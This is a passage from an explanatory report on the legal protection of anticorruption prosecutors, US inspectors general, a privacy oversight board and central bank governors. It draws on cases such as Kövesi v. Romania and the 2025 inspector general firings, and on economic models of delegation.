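Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate, the DNA, is a department of the national prosecution service. Its chief had more formal legal protection than most of the officials described so far. The European Court of Human Rights sets out the rules in *Kövesi v. Romania* (2020). The justice minister proposed a candidate, a council that manages the careers of judges and prosecutors endorsed the proposal, and the president appointed the chief for three years, renewable once. Removal took the same three steps and was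 allowed only if the chief no longer qualified for the post, had managed it badly, or had received a disciplinary sanction.

Laura Codruța Kövesi took over the DNA in May 2013. Over the next five years it sent 68 senior politicians to court, including 14 serving or former ministers and 53 members of parliament, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s anticorruption department sends 68 officials to court in 5 years* (2018). By July 2018, 37 of them had received final sentences. The DNA also indicted a sitting prime minister, Victor Ponta, whom the courts later acquitted.

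In January 2017 a new government issued an emergency decree that decriminalized some abuse of office that caused less than about €44,000 in damage. Huge protests followed. The DNA investigated how ministers had adopted the decree, found no corruption, and passed the file to other prosecutors, who could examine possible offences such as the destruction of documents. The Constitutional Court ruled that the DNA had no authority to investigate the making of a decree.

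A year later the justice minister proposed Kövesi's removal. He cited that ruling, her refusal to appear before a parliamentary inquiry, and a rise in acquittals. But his report devoted twelve pages to her public statements, many of them criticisms of the government's plans for the justice system. The judicial council examined his complaints and found no evidence of poor management. An inspection he had requested had reached a similar conclusion in September 2017. The council refused to endorse the removal, and in April 2018 President Klaus Iohannis refused to sign it.

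The prime minister took the president's refusal to the Constitutional Court. Romania's constitution places prosecutors "under the authority of the Minister of Justice", and in May six of the nine judges ruled that this gave the minister the final say. They held that the council's opinion was only advice, and that the president could check whether the minister had followed the procedure but not whether his reasons were sound. The court could not examine the reasons either. President Iohannis signed the dismissal decree on July 9. The statute still listed grounds for dismissal, but nobody outside the ministry could enforce them, so for-cause removal had come close to removal at will.

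Kövesi complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously for her in May 2020. Romania's government argued that she should first have challenged the decree in the administrative courts. The European court answered that those courts could check only formalities, such as whether the minister had made a proposal and the president had signed the decree, and could not hear her complaint that the minister had punished her for her opinions. It held that Romania had therefore denied her access to a court. It also held that Romania had violated her freedom of expression, because speaking about reforms that affected corruption cases was part of her job, and her dismissal would discourage other prosecutors and judges from speaking.

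The judgment came a year after Kövesi's term would have ended, too late for her to serve the rest of it. She had not asked for damages, and by then she was the first head of the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The judgment did help her successors. Under a law that took effect in December 2022, Romania's High Court can review the legality and merits of such a removal under an emergency procedure, according to the Council of Europe's *Romania* (2023). The Council of Europe's *Kövesi v. Romania* adds that the law provides for reinstating a prosecutor whose removal was unlawful. The emergency procedure matters because an ordinary lawsuit can easily outlast a three-year term.

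Kövesi's critics had some serious complaints. In January 2019 the Constitutional Court found that prosecutors had breached the constitution through secret agreements to cooperate with the domestic intelligence service. Kövesi had signed one of these agreements in an earlier post. A full court hearing on her dismissal would have been a better way to test complaints about her conduct than a minister's report.

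Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate (DNA) issued 196 indictments in 2018, down from 381 in 2017. It attributed the drop to fewer complaints from the public and other institutions, fewer prosecutors and changes in the law. Complaints had been falling since 2015, and Kövesi was in charge for half of 2018, so her dismissal cannot explain the whole drop. The DNA also continued to pursue senior politicians, prosecuting a former prime minister, two ministers and seven members of parliament in 2021, according to a newsletter from IAACA (2022), an international association of anti-corruption authorities. Radio Romania International's *Annual report of anti-corruption prosecutors* (2026) reported that the DNA sent 114 indictments to court and signed plea agreements in 250 cases in 2025. Romania's politicians removed the DNA's leader and changed some of the laws it enforced, but they left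 most of the institution in place.

### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and crimes against humanity, gives its prosecutor about as much formal protection as a law can. Its member states elect the prosecutor for a single nine-year term and can remove him or her only if a majority of them finds serious misconduct or an inability to do the job. The United States is not a member and has no vote. In February 2025, three months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, President Trump authorized sanctions on the court's officials. By the end of the year, his administration had sanctioned the prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges. The sanctions freeze any assets they hold in the United States, bar them from entering the country, and forbid Americans to do business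 with them. Many foreign banks and online services also comply, so judges living in Europe have lost the use of credit cards and everyday accounts. Rules on removal can't prevent this kind of pressure, because the sanctions make officials' private lives difficult without removing them from their posts. The governments of the places where they live could ease the pressure somewhat, for example by requiring local banks to keep serving them.

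### Comparing prosecutors across countries

Individual cases cannot show how often formal protection works. *Do Independent Prosecutors Deter Political Corruption* (van Aaken, Feld and Voigt, 2010) compared 78 countries, scoring each from 0 to 1 on formal and actual independence. The formal score used up to 21 items from legal texts, such as who appoints and removes senior prosecutors, how long they serve, and whether ministers can give them orders about particular cases. The actual score used up to seven items on what governments had done, including how many prosecutors they had forced out between 1991 and 2000, how often they had changed the laws on prosecuting members of the government, and whether prosecutors' pay and budgets had kept pace with inflation.

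Van Aaken and colleagues found that countries whose prosecutors had more actual independence had less corruption among officials, and that this result was robust. Formal and actual independence were weakly negatively correlated, at −0.214. Countries with better protection on paper tended to interfere slightly more in practice, although one score accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the other. Researchers have found similar gaps between law and practice at central banks.

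Redpath (2024) notes in *Prosecutorial Independence and the Prosecution of Corruption* that the measure of actual independence records how governments treat prosecutors, not whether prosecutors act without bias. A country can get a high score if its prosecutors are obedient, because the government has no need to dismiss them. A dismissal like Kövesi's would lower Romania's score, even though she lost her job after acting independently.

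In a study published online in 2017 and in a journal issue in 2019, Voigt and Wulf used the same scores for 76 countries to examine what explains actual independence. In the preprint, a 10-point rise on a 100-point scale of press freedom was associated with a 0.10 increase in actual independence. Countries with an English common-law tradition scored about 0.22 higher than those with German, Scandinavian or socialist legal traditions. The overall score for formal independence had no detectable effect, but its estimated coefficient was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.30, so the data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

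A free press plausibly protects prosecutors by making interference more damaging to a government, which fits the protests in Guatemala and Romania. Countries whose members of parliament had immunity from prosecution also scored 0.19 higher, though this estimate was only marginally significant. Voigt and Wulf suggest that politicians who are safe from prosecution have less reason to control prosecutors. If so, immunity is a poor way to protect an oversight body, because it reduces interference by putting powerful people out of the body's reach.

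Some results for individual rules seem backwards. Actual independence was 0.17 lower where ministers could give prosecutors no instructions at all than where they could intervene in specific cases. It was 0.39 lower where the head of the prosecution service could not instruct individual prosecutors than where the head could. As expected, countries that let any prosecutor indict a public figure, instead of reserving the decision for top prosecutors, scored 0.07 higher, but that estimate rests on only 50 countries and was only marginally significant.

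Poor independence more likely leads to protective laws than the other way around, so these numbers are weak grounds for giving ministers more control. Countries with bad records of interference may pass such laws because foreign donors or their own citizens demand them, while countries whose governments already leave prosecutors alone may see no need. Voigt and Wulf, who propose this explanation, found that countries that had reformed their criminal justice systems since 1990 averaged 0.52 on formal independence, against 0.42 for the rest. This fits their explanation but does not show that the reforms had no effect.

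Reverse causation could also affect the link between independence and corruption. Independent prosecutors may deter corrupt officials, but corrupt officials have more reason to get rid of independent prosecutors. In *The Independence of Prosecutors and Government Accountability*, Gutmann and Voigt (2019) looked more directly at what prosecutors do and found, using a new measure of independence, that independent prosecutors were more likely to prosecute public officials.

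Comparing countries at a single point in time also cannot show whether a reform made prosecutors freer than before, as Redpath points out. Following one country through a reform would be more informative, but the law's effect can still be hard to isolate. In Indonesia, the new law, Firli's chairmanship and the pandemic all came within six months of each other.

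## Inspectors general inside the US government

In October 1978, the same month it created the independent counsel, Congress put inspectors general inside 12 US departments and agencies. Unlike an independent counsel, an inspector general has a permanent office, looks mostly for waste, fraud and mismanagement, and cannot charge anyone with a crime.

### What an inspector general can do

The Inspector General Act of 1978 places each inspector general under the supervision of the agency's head but tightly limits that supervision. *Inspectors General* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the rules. An agency head cannot stop an audit, investigation or subpoena, apart from limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The inspector general reports on the office's work twice a year, and the agency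 head must send each report to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but cannot alter the text.

Inspectors general also have substantial powers to investigate. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2018) lists direct access to the agency's records, subpoenas for documents, interviews under oath and control over hiring. They can report crimes straight to the Justice Department, but they cannot prosecute, fine a contractor, discipline an official or order an agency to stop an activity. Their reports have an effect only if an agency head, a prosecutor or Congress decides to act on them.

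Congress funds the offices. The president's budget request must show how much each inspector general asked for, so legislators can see when the White House has proposed less.

The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments, and the Senate confirms them. In 1988 Congress added a second group at smaller bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation, where the agency head appoints and can remove the inspector general. In 2017 each group had 32 of the 64 offices operating under the Act. Whoever makes the appointment must ignore political affiliation and choose for integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigation. Most inspectors general have no fixed term.

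An inspector general appointed by the agency's head has an obvious reason to go easy on the agency. Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, compared offices led by such appointees with offices whose leaders were confirmed by the Senate. They counted the audits completed and investigations closed in 21 half-yearly reports from each of 54 offices, covering April 2005 to September 2015. Offices with Senate-confirmed leaders were more productive. Output also varied with who was president and how close the office was to the president, so the law had not fully insulated the offices from politics. Kempf and Cabrera add that there is no evidence that presidents, Congress or agency heads directed the work.

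The number of audits is a rough measure of independence, because an office could close hundreds of small cases against contractors without ever challenging the secretary who runs the department. Senate-confirmed inspectors general also tend to work in the largest departments, where there is more to investigate, so it is hard to separate the effect of Senate confirmation from that of the department.

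### The removal rule before 2025

The 1978 Act let the president dismiss an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told both houses of Congress the reason. Ronald Reagan dismissed about 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on his first day in office in January 1981. Members of both parties objected, and he later reappointed five of those he had dismissed. George H. W. Bush asked the inspectors general to resign in 1989 but backed down. Later presidents mostly left them in place when the White House changed hands, although the law did not require it.

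In 2008 Congress required the president to give reasons at least 30 days before removing an inspector general. In Brookings' *Watchdogs at large* (2020), law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell writes that the requirement had "little bite in practice". Presidents would announce a removal and put the inspector general on leave for the 30 days, as Barack Obama did in 2009 with Gerald Walpin, the national service agency's inspector general.

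In about six weeks in the spring of 2020, Donald Trump moved against five officials running inspector general offices. He fired Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, who had handled the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. He also fired Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, at the urging of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. Linick's office had been examining Pompeo's use of staff for personal errands. The only reason Trump gave Congress for either firing was that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in the inspector general.

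The other three were not confirmed inspectors general, so the notice rule did not cover them. Trump replaced the Transportation Department's acting inspector general with a political appointee who also ran one of the department's agencies. He announced a replacement for Christi Grimm after she reported severe shortages of hospital supplies during the pandemic, though she stayed on as deputy and kept doing the inspector general's job.

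Glenn Fine's removal at the Defense Department was less direct. Fine had led the office for years as its deputy, and his peers had just chosen him to oversee more than $2 trillion in pandemic spending. The law on vacancies no longer allowed Trump to name an acting head, because the post had been empty for too long. Trump regained that power by nominating someone for the permanent job. He then named another agency's inspector general as acting head, so Fine could no longer oversee the pandemic money.

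Some legislators wanted to allow removal only for cause, and the House included this protection in a 2020 spending bill. O'Connell had doubts, partly because the bill set no fixed terms, so an inspector general who avoided misconduct could have stayed for life. Adding terms might have made vacancies worse, because posts with fixed terms usually take longer to fill. An earlier panel of inspectors general and their supporters had also feared that such protection would isolate inspectors general from their agencies. That worry is reasonable because inspectors general depend on agency staff for information, but it does not address the fear of dismissal, and the panel met before the removals of 2020.

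Congress chose a milder reform in 2022. The president still needs no particular grounds to remove an inspector general, but must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days in advance, and has less freedom to put the inspector general on leave in the meantime. Only the office's deputy or another official from an inspector general's office can serve as acting head, so the president can no longer bring in a political appointee from elsewhere in the department.

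### The 2025 firings and *Storch v. Hegseth*

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. They received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Trump had not given Congress the required notice or detailed reasons. The White House called the fired officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*.

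Counts of the firings differ. Lawfare describes a congressional committee report that counts 19 firings, including later ones at the Treasury and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Paul Martin, USAID's inspector general, lost his job on February 11, a day after his office reported that staff cuts and confusion over an aid freeze had weakened oversight of $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid.

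Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. They asked the court to declare that they still held their posts, to stop the government from obstructing them, and to award back pay. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law and praised each plaintiff's record, but she refused to reinstate them.

Courts generally order reinstatement only if losing a job causes harm that money cannot repair later. Reyes reasoned that Trump could have obeyed the Act by sending Congress his reasons, waiting 30 days and then firing the same people. The plaintiffs had therefore lost the chance to work for another month, which she did not consider irreparable. If she reinstated them, Trump could give proper notice and remove them again.

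The notice rule gave the fired inspectors general such a weak remedy partly because it exists mainly to benefit Congress. Legislators are supposed to use the 30 days to question the president's reasons and apply political pressure. Congress lost that opportunity in January 2025, but the inspectors general could not easily claim the loss as their own injury. A group of senators filed a brief supporting them, but Congress did not sue.

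A for-cause rule gives a dismissed official more to gain from suing, because a president without a valid reason cannot lawfully repeat the dismissal a month later. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor with that protection, stayed in her post while she fought her dismissal in *Trump v. Cook*. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, had weaker protection. Judge Jesse Furman explained in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026) that the government could remove prosecutors of her rank only for reasons that would "promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to reply. The government fired her by email in July 2025 without meeting either condition. In October 2026, Furman held that the firing was unlawful and granted her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*.

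The inspectors general may still win money. Reyes paused their case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. As of that month, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* listed no appeal against her refusal to reinstate them. The amount could depend on whether she treats the dismissals as a failure to give 30 days' notice or as having had no legal effect.

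The government may still persuade her that the notice rule is unconstitutional. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, argued for the government's side in the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025) that the Constitution makes removal at will the default and that the exceptions do not cover inspectors general. *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. But a duty to wait and explain restricts the president much less than a list of permitted reasons for removal, so the notice rule could survive even if a for-cause rule would not.

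### Vacancies and acting heads

Inspector general posts were often vacant well before 2025. GAO found that 53 of the 64 offices had at least one vacancy between 2007 and 2016, with the total time vacant ranging from two weeks to six years per office. O'Connell reports that more than a quarter of inspector general nominations from 1981 to 2016 failed. In Obama's last year, Senate Republicans blocked all 12 of his nominees.

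At the end of 2025, 29 of the 72 inspector general posts were vacant, including 55% of the 38 presidentially appointed ones, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from the advocacy group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. That is about 21 vacancies among the presidentially appointed posts and eight among the other 34. In September 2017, too, ten of the 12 vacancies were in Senate-confirmed posts. Senate confirmation may produce a stronger inspector general, but it also leaves more offices without one. Trump's firings did not create all of the vacancies. The Treasury post had been empty for more than six years by August 2025, according to the official list in *Inspectors General Vacancies*.

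GAO's 2018 survey is the best evidence on how much a vacant inspector general post matters. GAO surveyed nine acting inspectors general and a random sample of staff from offices with vacancies of more than a year between 2014 and 2016. It also surveyed the permanent inspectors general then in office, 50 of whom replied. Response rates ranged from 71% to 100%.

Most people saw little effect on daily work. At least eight of the nine acting heads reported no impact on each aspect of planning and carrying out audits and investigations. Between 49% and 69% of staff also reported no impact, depending on the question, while 8% to 24% reported a negative one and 6% to 13% a positive one. More staff, about 36%, reported a negative impact on morale. Most permanent inspectors general did not think that acting heads were inherently less independent, but a similar majority thought they looked less independent,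 especially when they were applying for the permanent job.

Acting heads had some reason to rate themselves favorably, but their staff's answers supported the same conclusion. The bigger limitation is that GAO asked about vacancies before the removals of 2020. A career deputy who runs an office during a long delay in the Senate is in a very different position from an acting head whose predecessor the president has just replaced over a dispute with the department.

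The Education Department shows how insecure an inspector general's position has become. In 2025 the office's acting head, René Rocque, told Congress that the department had unreasonably denied or delayed access to information for an investigation of its staff cuts. Trump replaced her in July with Heidi Semann, which the 2022 law allowed because Semann also came from an inspector general's office. When Semann's time as acting head ran out, Mark Priebe took over. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2026) found that he served unlawfully from December 2025 to April 2026, because that act generally allows an acting head only 210 days, or 300 when a new president takes office. GAO must report such violations to Congress and the president, but it reported this one only in September, five months after it ended. It reported a violation at the Commerce Department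 on the same day.

Newhouse reports in *Trump's new Education IG nominee continues dizzying run of leadership changes* (2026) that Trump nominated Semann as permanent Education Department inspector general in May 2026, withdrew her name in September and nominated Priebe, who has defended the mass firing. Priebe left the office on the day of his nomination, and Rocque became acting head again.

### The replacements

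Many of Trump's first choices for permanent inspector general posts had worked in his administrations. Cheryl Mason, now inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, found that appointees with overtly political backgrounds had turned to alleged fraud in the states instead of scrutinizing their own agencies. One of them, a former Republican congressman, publicly praised Trump and attacked California's Democratic governor. Investigating fraud in state programs that spend federal money is a normal part of the job. But an inspector general who does little else leaves their own department largely unexamined, and nothing in the Act would force them to change priorities.

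Some later nominees looked more conventional. Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (2026) describes Don Berthiaume, Trump's choice for the Justice Department, as a career employee of an inspector general's office. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had fired as Interior's inspector general and who has criticized many of the replacements, called Berthiaume's nomination "a home run". Some offices were also still willing to take on sensitive subjects. In April 2026, the Justice Department's inspector general's office, then run by a deputy, announced an audit of whether the department had obeyed a law requiring it to release files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

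Greenblatt's former post shows the other pattern. To fill it, Trump nominated Dennis Kirk, a co-author of Project 2025, a conservative plan for reshaping the government. A Democratic congressman said in August 2026 that Kirk was already working in the inspector general's office before his formal nomination. The office would not say who had approved this or whether Kirk had access to investigations, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). Kirk promised the Senate independent oversight. Senate committees scheduled hearings or votes on him and three other nominees in a single week of November 2026, less than two months before Democrats were due to take control of the chamber.

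The Act's ban on considering political affiliation has no obvious enforcer apart from the Senate. When the president's party controls the Senate, senators who object to a nominee need votes from that party to block the nomination.

### The fight over the inspectors general's council

The White House has also put pressure on the inspectors general through their shared council, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). Congress created it in 2008 to train staff, set common standards and coordinate work that crosses agencies. CIGIE requested $22.5 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The 72 offices would contribute most of that, but the money has to pass through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

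In September 2025 OMB told the council that it would not release the funds for the coming year. A spokesperson told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and had in some cases lied to the public (*Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*). Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, demanded an explanation and the return of the money. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, enough to run the council until January 30, 2026 (Nextgov, *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it*, 2025). Objections from the president's own party probably helped, but OMB kept the power to withhold the money again.

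House Republicans then proposed abolishing the council. In July 2026, the House Oversight Committee approved a bill that would close it a year after enactment. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, offered by Representative James Comer (2026), would have OMB's director write the standards for inspections, plan government-wide projects and mediate disputes between inspectors general. Supporters had a real complaint about the council, because GAO had found significant failures in how its Integrity Committee handled accusations against inspectors general and their staff, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026).

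The watchdog group American Oversight objects in *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) that the bill would give the White House authority over inspectors general. Writing standards is different from blocking an audit, but OMB's director serves at the president's pleasure, and OMB had recently tried to defund the council. Congress could have fixed the complaints process without putting OMB in charge of the council's other functions.

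### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Each inspector general oversees one agency, while the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs across the government to see whether they respect people's rights. Congress made the board an independent agency in 2007. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent for staggered six-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The board can obtain classified records, but it can only advise. In 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended it the following year, after Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the program a scandal.

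In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so a single Republican remained and the board lost its quorum of three. It could no longer start new projects or issue reports as a board. Two of the dismissed members sued. The statute does not expressly limit removal, but a district judge ruled for them in May 2025 because he thought Congress could not have intended the president to control a board that exists to check the executive. An appeals court suspended that ruling while it considered the case.

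A quorum rule normally prevents one or two members from acting in a whole board's name. It also allowed the president to stop most of the board's work by dismissing three members, whereas an inspector general's deputy can take over as soon as the head leaves. Congress could let the remaining members act without a quorum, but in 2025 that would have left one person from the president's party speaking for a board meant to include both parties. A better rule, if the courts allowed it, would keep members in place after they were dismissed or their terms expired, until the Senate confirmed their successors.

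### Checking the government's own use of AI

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to flag suspected fraud, and the system wrongly accuses thousands of people. The agency's inspector general could obtain the contract, test results and error rates, question officials under oath, and subpoena the supplier's documents about the work. The office could publish its findings and recommend that the agency stop using the system. It could not compensate anyone, fine the supplier or order the agency to stop using the system, and it would have no say over what the supplier sold to private customers.

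Inspectors general have already begun auditing how agencies use AI. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had taken steps to govern its use of AI but needed to do more to ensure that the use was appropriate. Audits like this can reveal missing inventories, untested systems and violations of internal rules, which outsiders would struggle to discover. But they require AI expertise, which agencies are short of.

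The most dangerous uses of AI may be the hardest to inspect. The secretary of defense can stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons. The privacy board could examine AI in counterterrorism, and held a public forum on the subject in 2024, but its mandate does not cover ordinary policing, benefits or most military uses. If a president personally ordered a questionable use of AI, the inspector general and the board would be investigating someone who had shown he could dismiss their leaders.

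Many agencies can also buy the same AI model, so a dozen inspectors general might investigate the same flaw, each with access to only part of the evidence. The council is responsible for coordinating them, but the House bill would give that job to OMB, which also writes the rules on how federal agencies may use AI.

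## Central banks and the protection of their governors

A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate that affects what households and firms pay to borrow. Low rates encourage spending and hiring, but rates that stay too low for too long cause inflation. For much of the twentieth century, finance ministers in many countries set interest rates themselves or could overrule the people who did. Since about 1990, most rich countries and many poorer ones have let a central bank set rates without taking orders from ministers. Economists have studied this kind of independence longer, and with more data, than any other.

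### Why a government might bind itself

It is odd for an elected government to give up a power as useful as control of interest rates. The usual explanation is that nobody believes a promise of low inflation from someone who would gain by breaking it. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, worked out the argument mathematically. In a simplified version, the government tries to keep the following "loss" as small as possible:

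loss = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages and prices, both in percent. If inflation exceeds what they expected, wages fall relative to prices, so firms hire and produce more. Each percentage point of surprise inflation raises output by b percentage points. The government wants output to be k percentage points above its normal level, perhaps because taxes or monopolies keep the normal level too low. The weight it puts on missing this output goal, relative to inflation, is λ. The ideal inflation rate in this version is zero.

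Suppose that b = 1, k = 3 and λ = 1, and that the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, output stays 3 points short of the goal and the loss is 3² = 9. If it allows 1.5% inflation, output rises by 1.5 points and the loss is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The government therefore has a reason to break its promise, and workers and firms can work this out. But if they expect 1.5%, the government's best choice becomes 2.25%, and if they expect that, it becomes higher still. Expectations and the government's choice match only at 3%, where a further surprise is no longer worth the extra inflation.

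The general result takes two steps. The government treats πᵉ as fixed and chooses the π that makes the loss smallest, which means setting the derivative to zero:

π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

People who understand the government's incentives will expect exactly the inflation it chooses, so πᵉ = π. The surprise term disappears, which leaves

π = λbk

With the numbers above, inflation is 3% and output is no higher than normal. The loss is 9 + 9 = 18, twice what it would be if the government could bind itself to zero inflation.

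A government that cares about its reputation may resist the temptation without a formal rule. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) found that reputation works only partly. In their example, inflation ends up between the ideal rate and the higher rate that would result if policymakers had no reputation to protect. It is closer to the higher rate when policymakers care little about the future, which is roughly the position of a government that expects to lose an election in six months.

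Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.2 instead of 1, inflation falls from 3% to 0.6%. The loss, measured with the public's weights, is then 0.6² + 9 = 9.36, close to the 9 that a fully credible promise of zero inflation would achieve.

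The disadvantage appears when something unexpected hits the economy. Suppose a jump in oil prices cuts output by 3 points after workers and firms have agreed on wages. A policymaker who shared the public's priorities would accept enough extra inflation to recover half the lost output, but Rogoff's banker would recover only a sixth. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because one who cared only about inflation would let too many people lose their jobs in a slump.

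Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that an explicit inflation target can avoid this trade-off. In the simplest case, if a bank shares the public's priorities but has a target below the rate the public wants, inflation will end up at the rate the public wants and the bank will still respond properly to shocks. In the example, the target would have to be −3%, which no government would announce. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested the simpler solution that central bankers stop trying to push output above its normal level, which makes k zero and removes the problem.

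Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) made a more damaging objection, that delegation only moves the temptation elsewhere. A government that would break a promise about inflation could also break its promise to leave the banker alone. Delegation therefore helps only if overruling or replacing the banker would be difficult or politically damaging, which depends largely on the rules about tenure and removal and on whether anyone enforces them.

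### Scoring independence

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. Each law's score is a weighted average of its marks, between 0 and 1, on 16 items. Limits on the bank's lending to the government carry half the weight, because governments have often caused inflation by making the central bank finance their spending. Rules on the governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other jobs carry a fifth. Rules on who decides monetary policy and what goals the bank must pursue carry the rest.

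The dismissal rule makes up only about 5% of the total score. A law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83 on this item, while one that lets the government dismiss the governor unconditionally scores zero. So a country could go from strong protection to none and lose only about 0.04 points overall. If McCallum is right, that loss is far too small, because a governor who can be dismissed at any time may not dare to use the bank's other legal protections.

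Davide Romelli's newer index, in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (2022), has 42 items and covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. It adds items on the bank's finances, such as who decides its budget and who must restore its capital after losses, and on the bank's duties to report to the public. Romelli also scored the laws year by year, which makes it easier to compare a country before and after a reform. But both indexes measure formal independence, so they cannot show whether politicians obey the law.

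### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had much lower inflation. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% a year, while Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent, averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Countries with independent banks therefore seemed to get low inflation without the trade-off that Rogoff had predicted.

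With only 16 countries, a few unusual ones can have a large influence on the result. Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a much better predictor. Countries that changed governors often tended to have high inflation. Argentina had the highest turnover, averaging almost one new governor a year.

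Turnover is a rough measure of actual independence. If a country replaces its governor more than once every four years on average, governors leave sooner than most elected governments do, and many were probably pushed out. As with the scores for prosecutors, a low rate is harder to interpret, because an obedient governor can keep the job for decades. High inflation can also cause turnover, because governments dismiss governors who fail to control it. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008) that governors were more likely to leave office when inflation was high.

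Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that even in rich countries, the law might not be the cause of low inflation. In his view, a central bank can fight inflation only if a strong political constituency supports it. The most important one is the financial sector, because lenders lose money when prices rise unexpectedly. A country with powerful opponents of inflation is likely to have both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the two would go together even if the law had no effect. Germany fits this account well, because many Germans associated inflation with the collapse of their currency in 1923, and a government that attacked the central bank risked losing votes.

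Posen's argument probably explains part of the correlation, but the law could still matter. A public that dislikes inflation may not notice a small, badly timed rate cut before an election, and a legal ban on ministerial orders gives the bank a way to refuse to make one. Public support would then protect the law, which would help the bank resist pressure on decisions the public does not follow closely.

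*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compares the effects of central bank reform in countries grouped by how tightly courts, parliaments and other institutions restrained the executive. Reform reduced inflation most where these restraints were moderate. It did little where they were strong, apparently because the government already behaved well, and little where they were weak, because a government that could ignore the constitution could also ignore the central bank law. Inflation was falling in most of the world in the 1990s, when many countries passed such laws, so the effect of the reforms is hard to isolate. But the explanation also fits what happened to protected prosecutors in Romania and Guatemala, whose safety depended on institutions outside their own offices.

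Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs that when reform did reduce inflation, government spending tended to rise. A government that rewards its supporters with cheap money may find another way to reward them once it loses control of the central bank.

### Turkey's dismissed governors

A 2001 Turkish law made the central bank independent, gave its governor a five-year term and set narrow grounds for dismissal. Inflation, which had been above 50%, fell to single digits within a few years. In July 2018 Turkey moved to a presidential system. New decrees let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the governor alone and removed the five-year term from the law.

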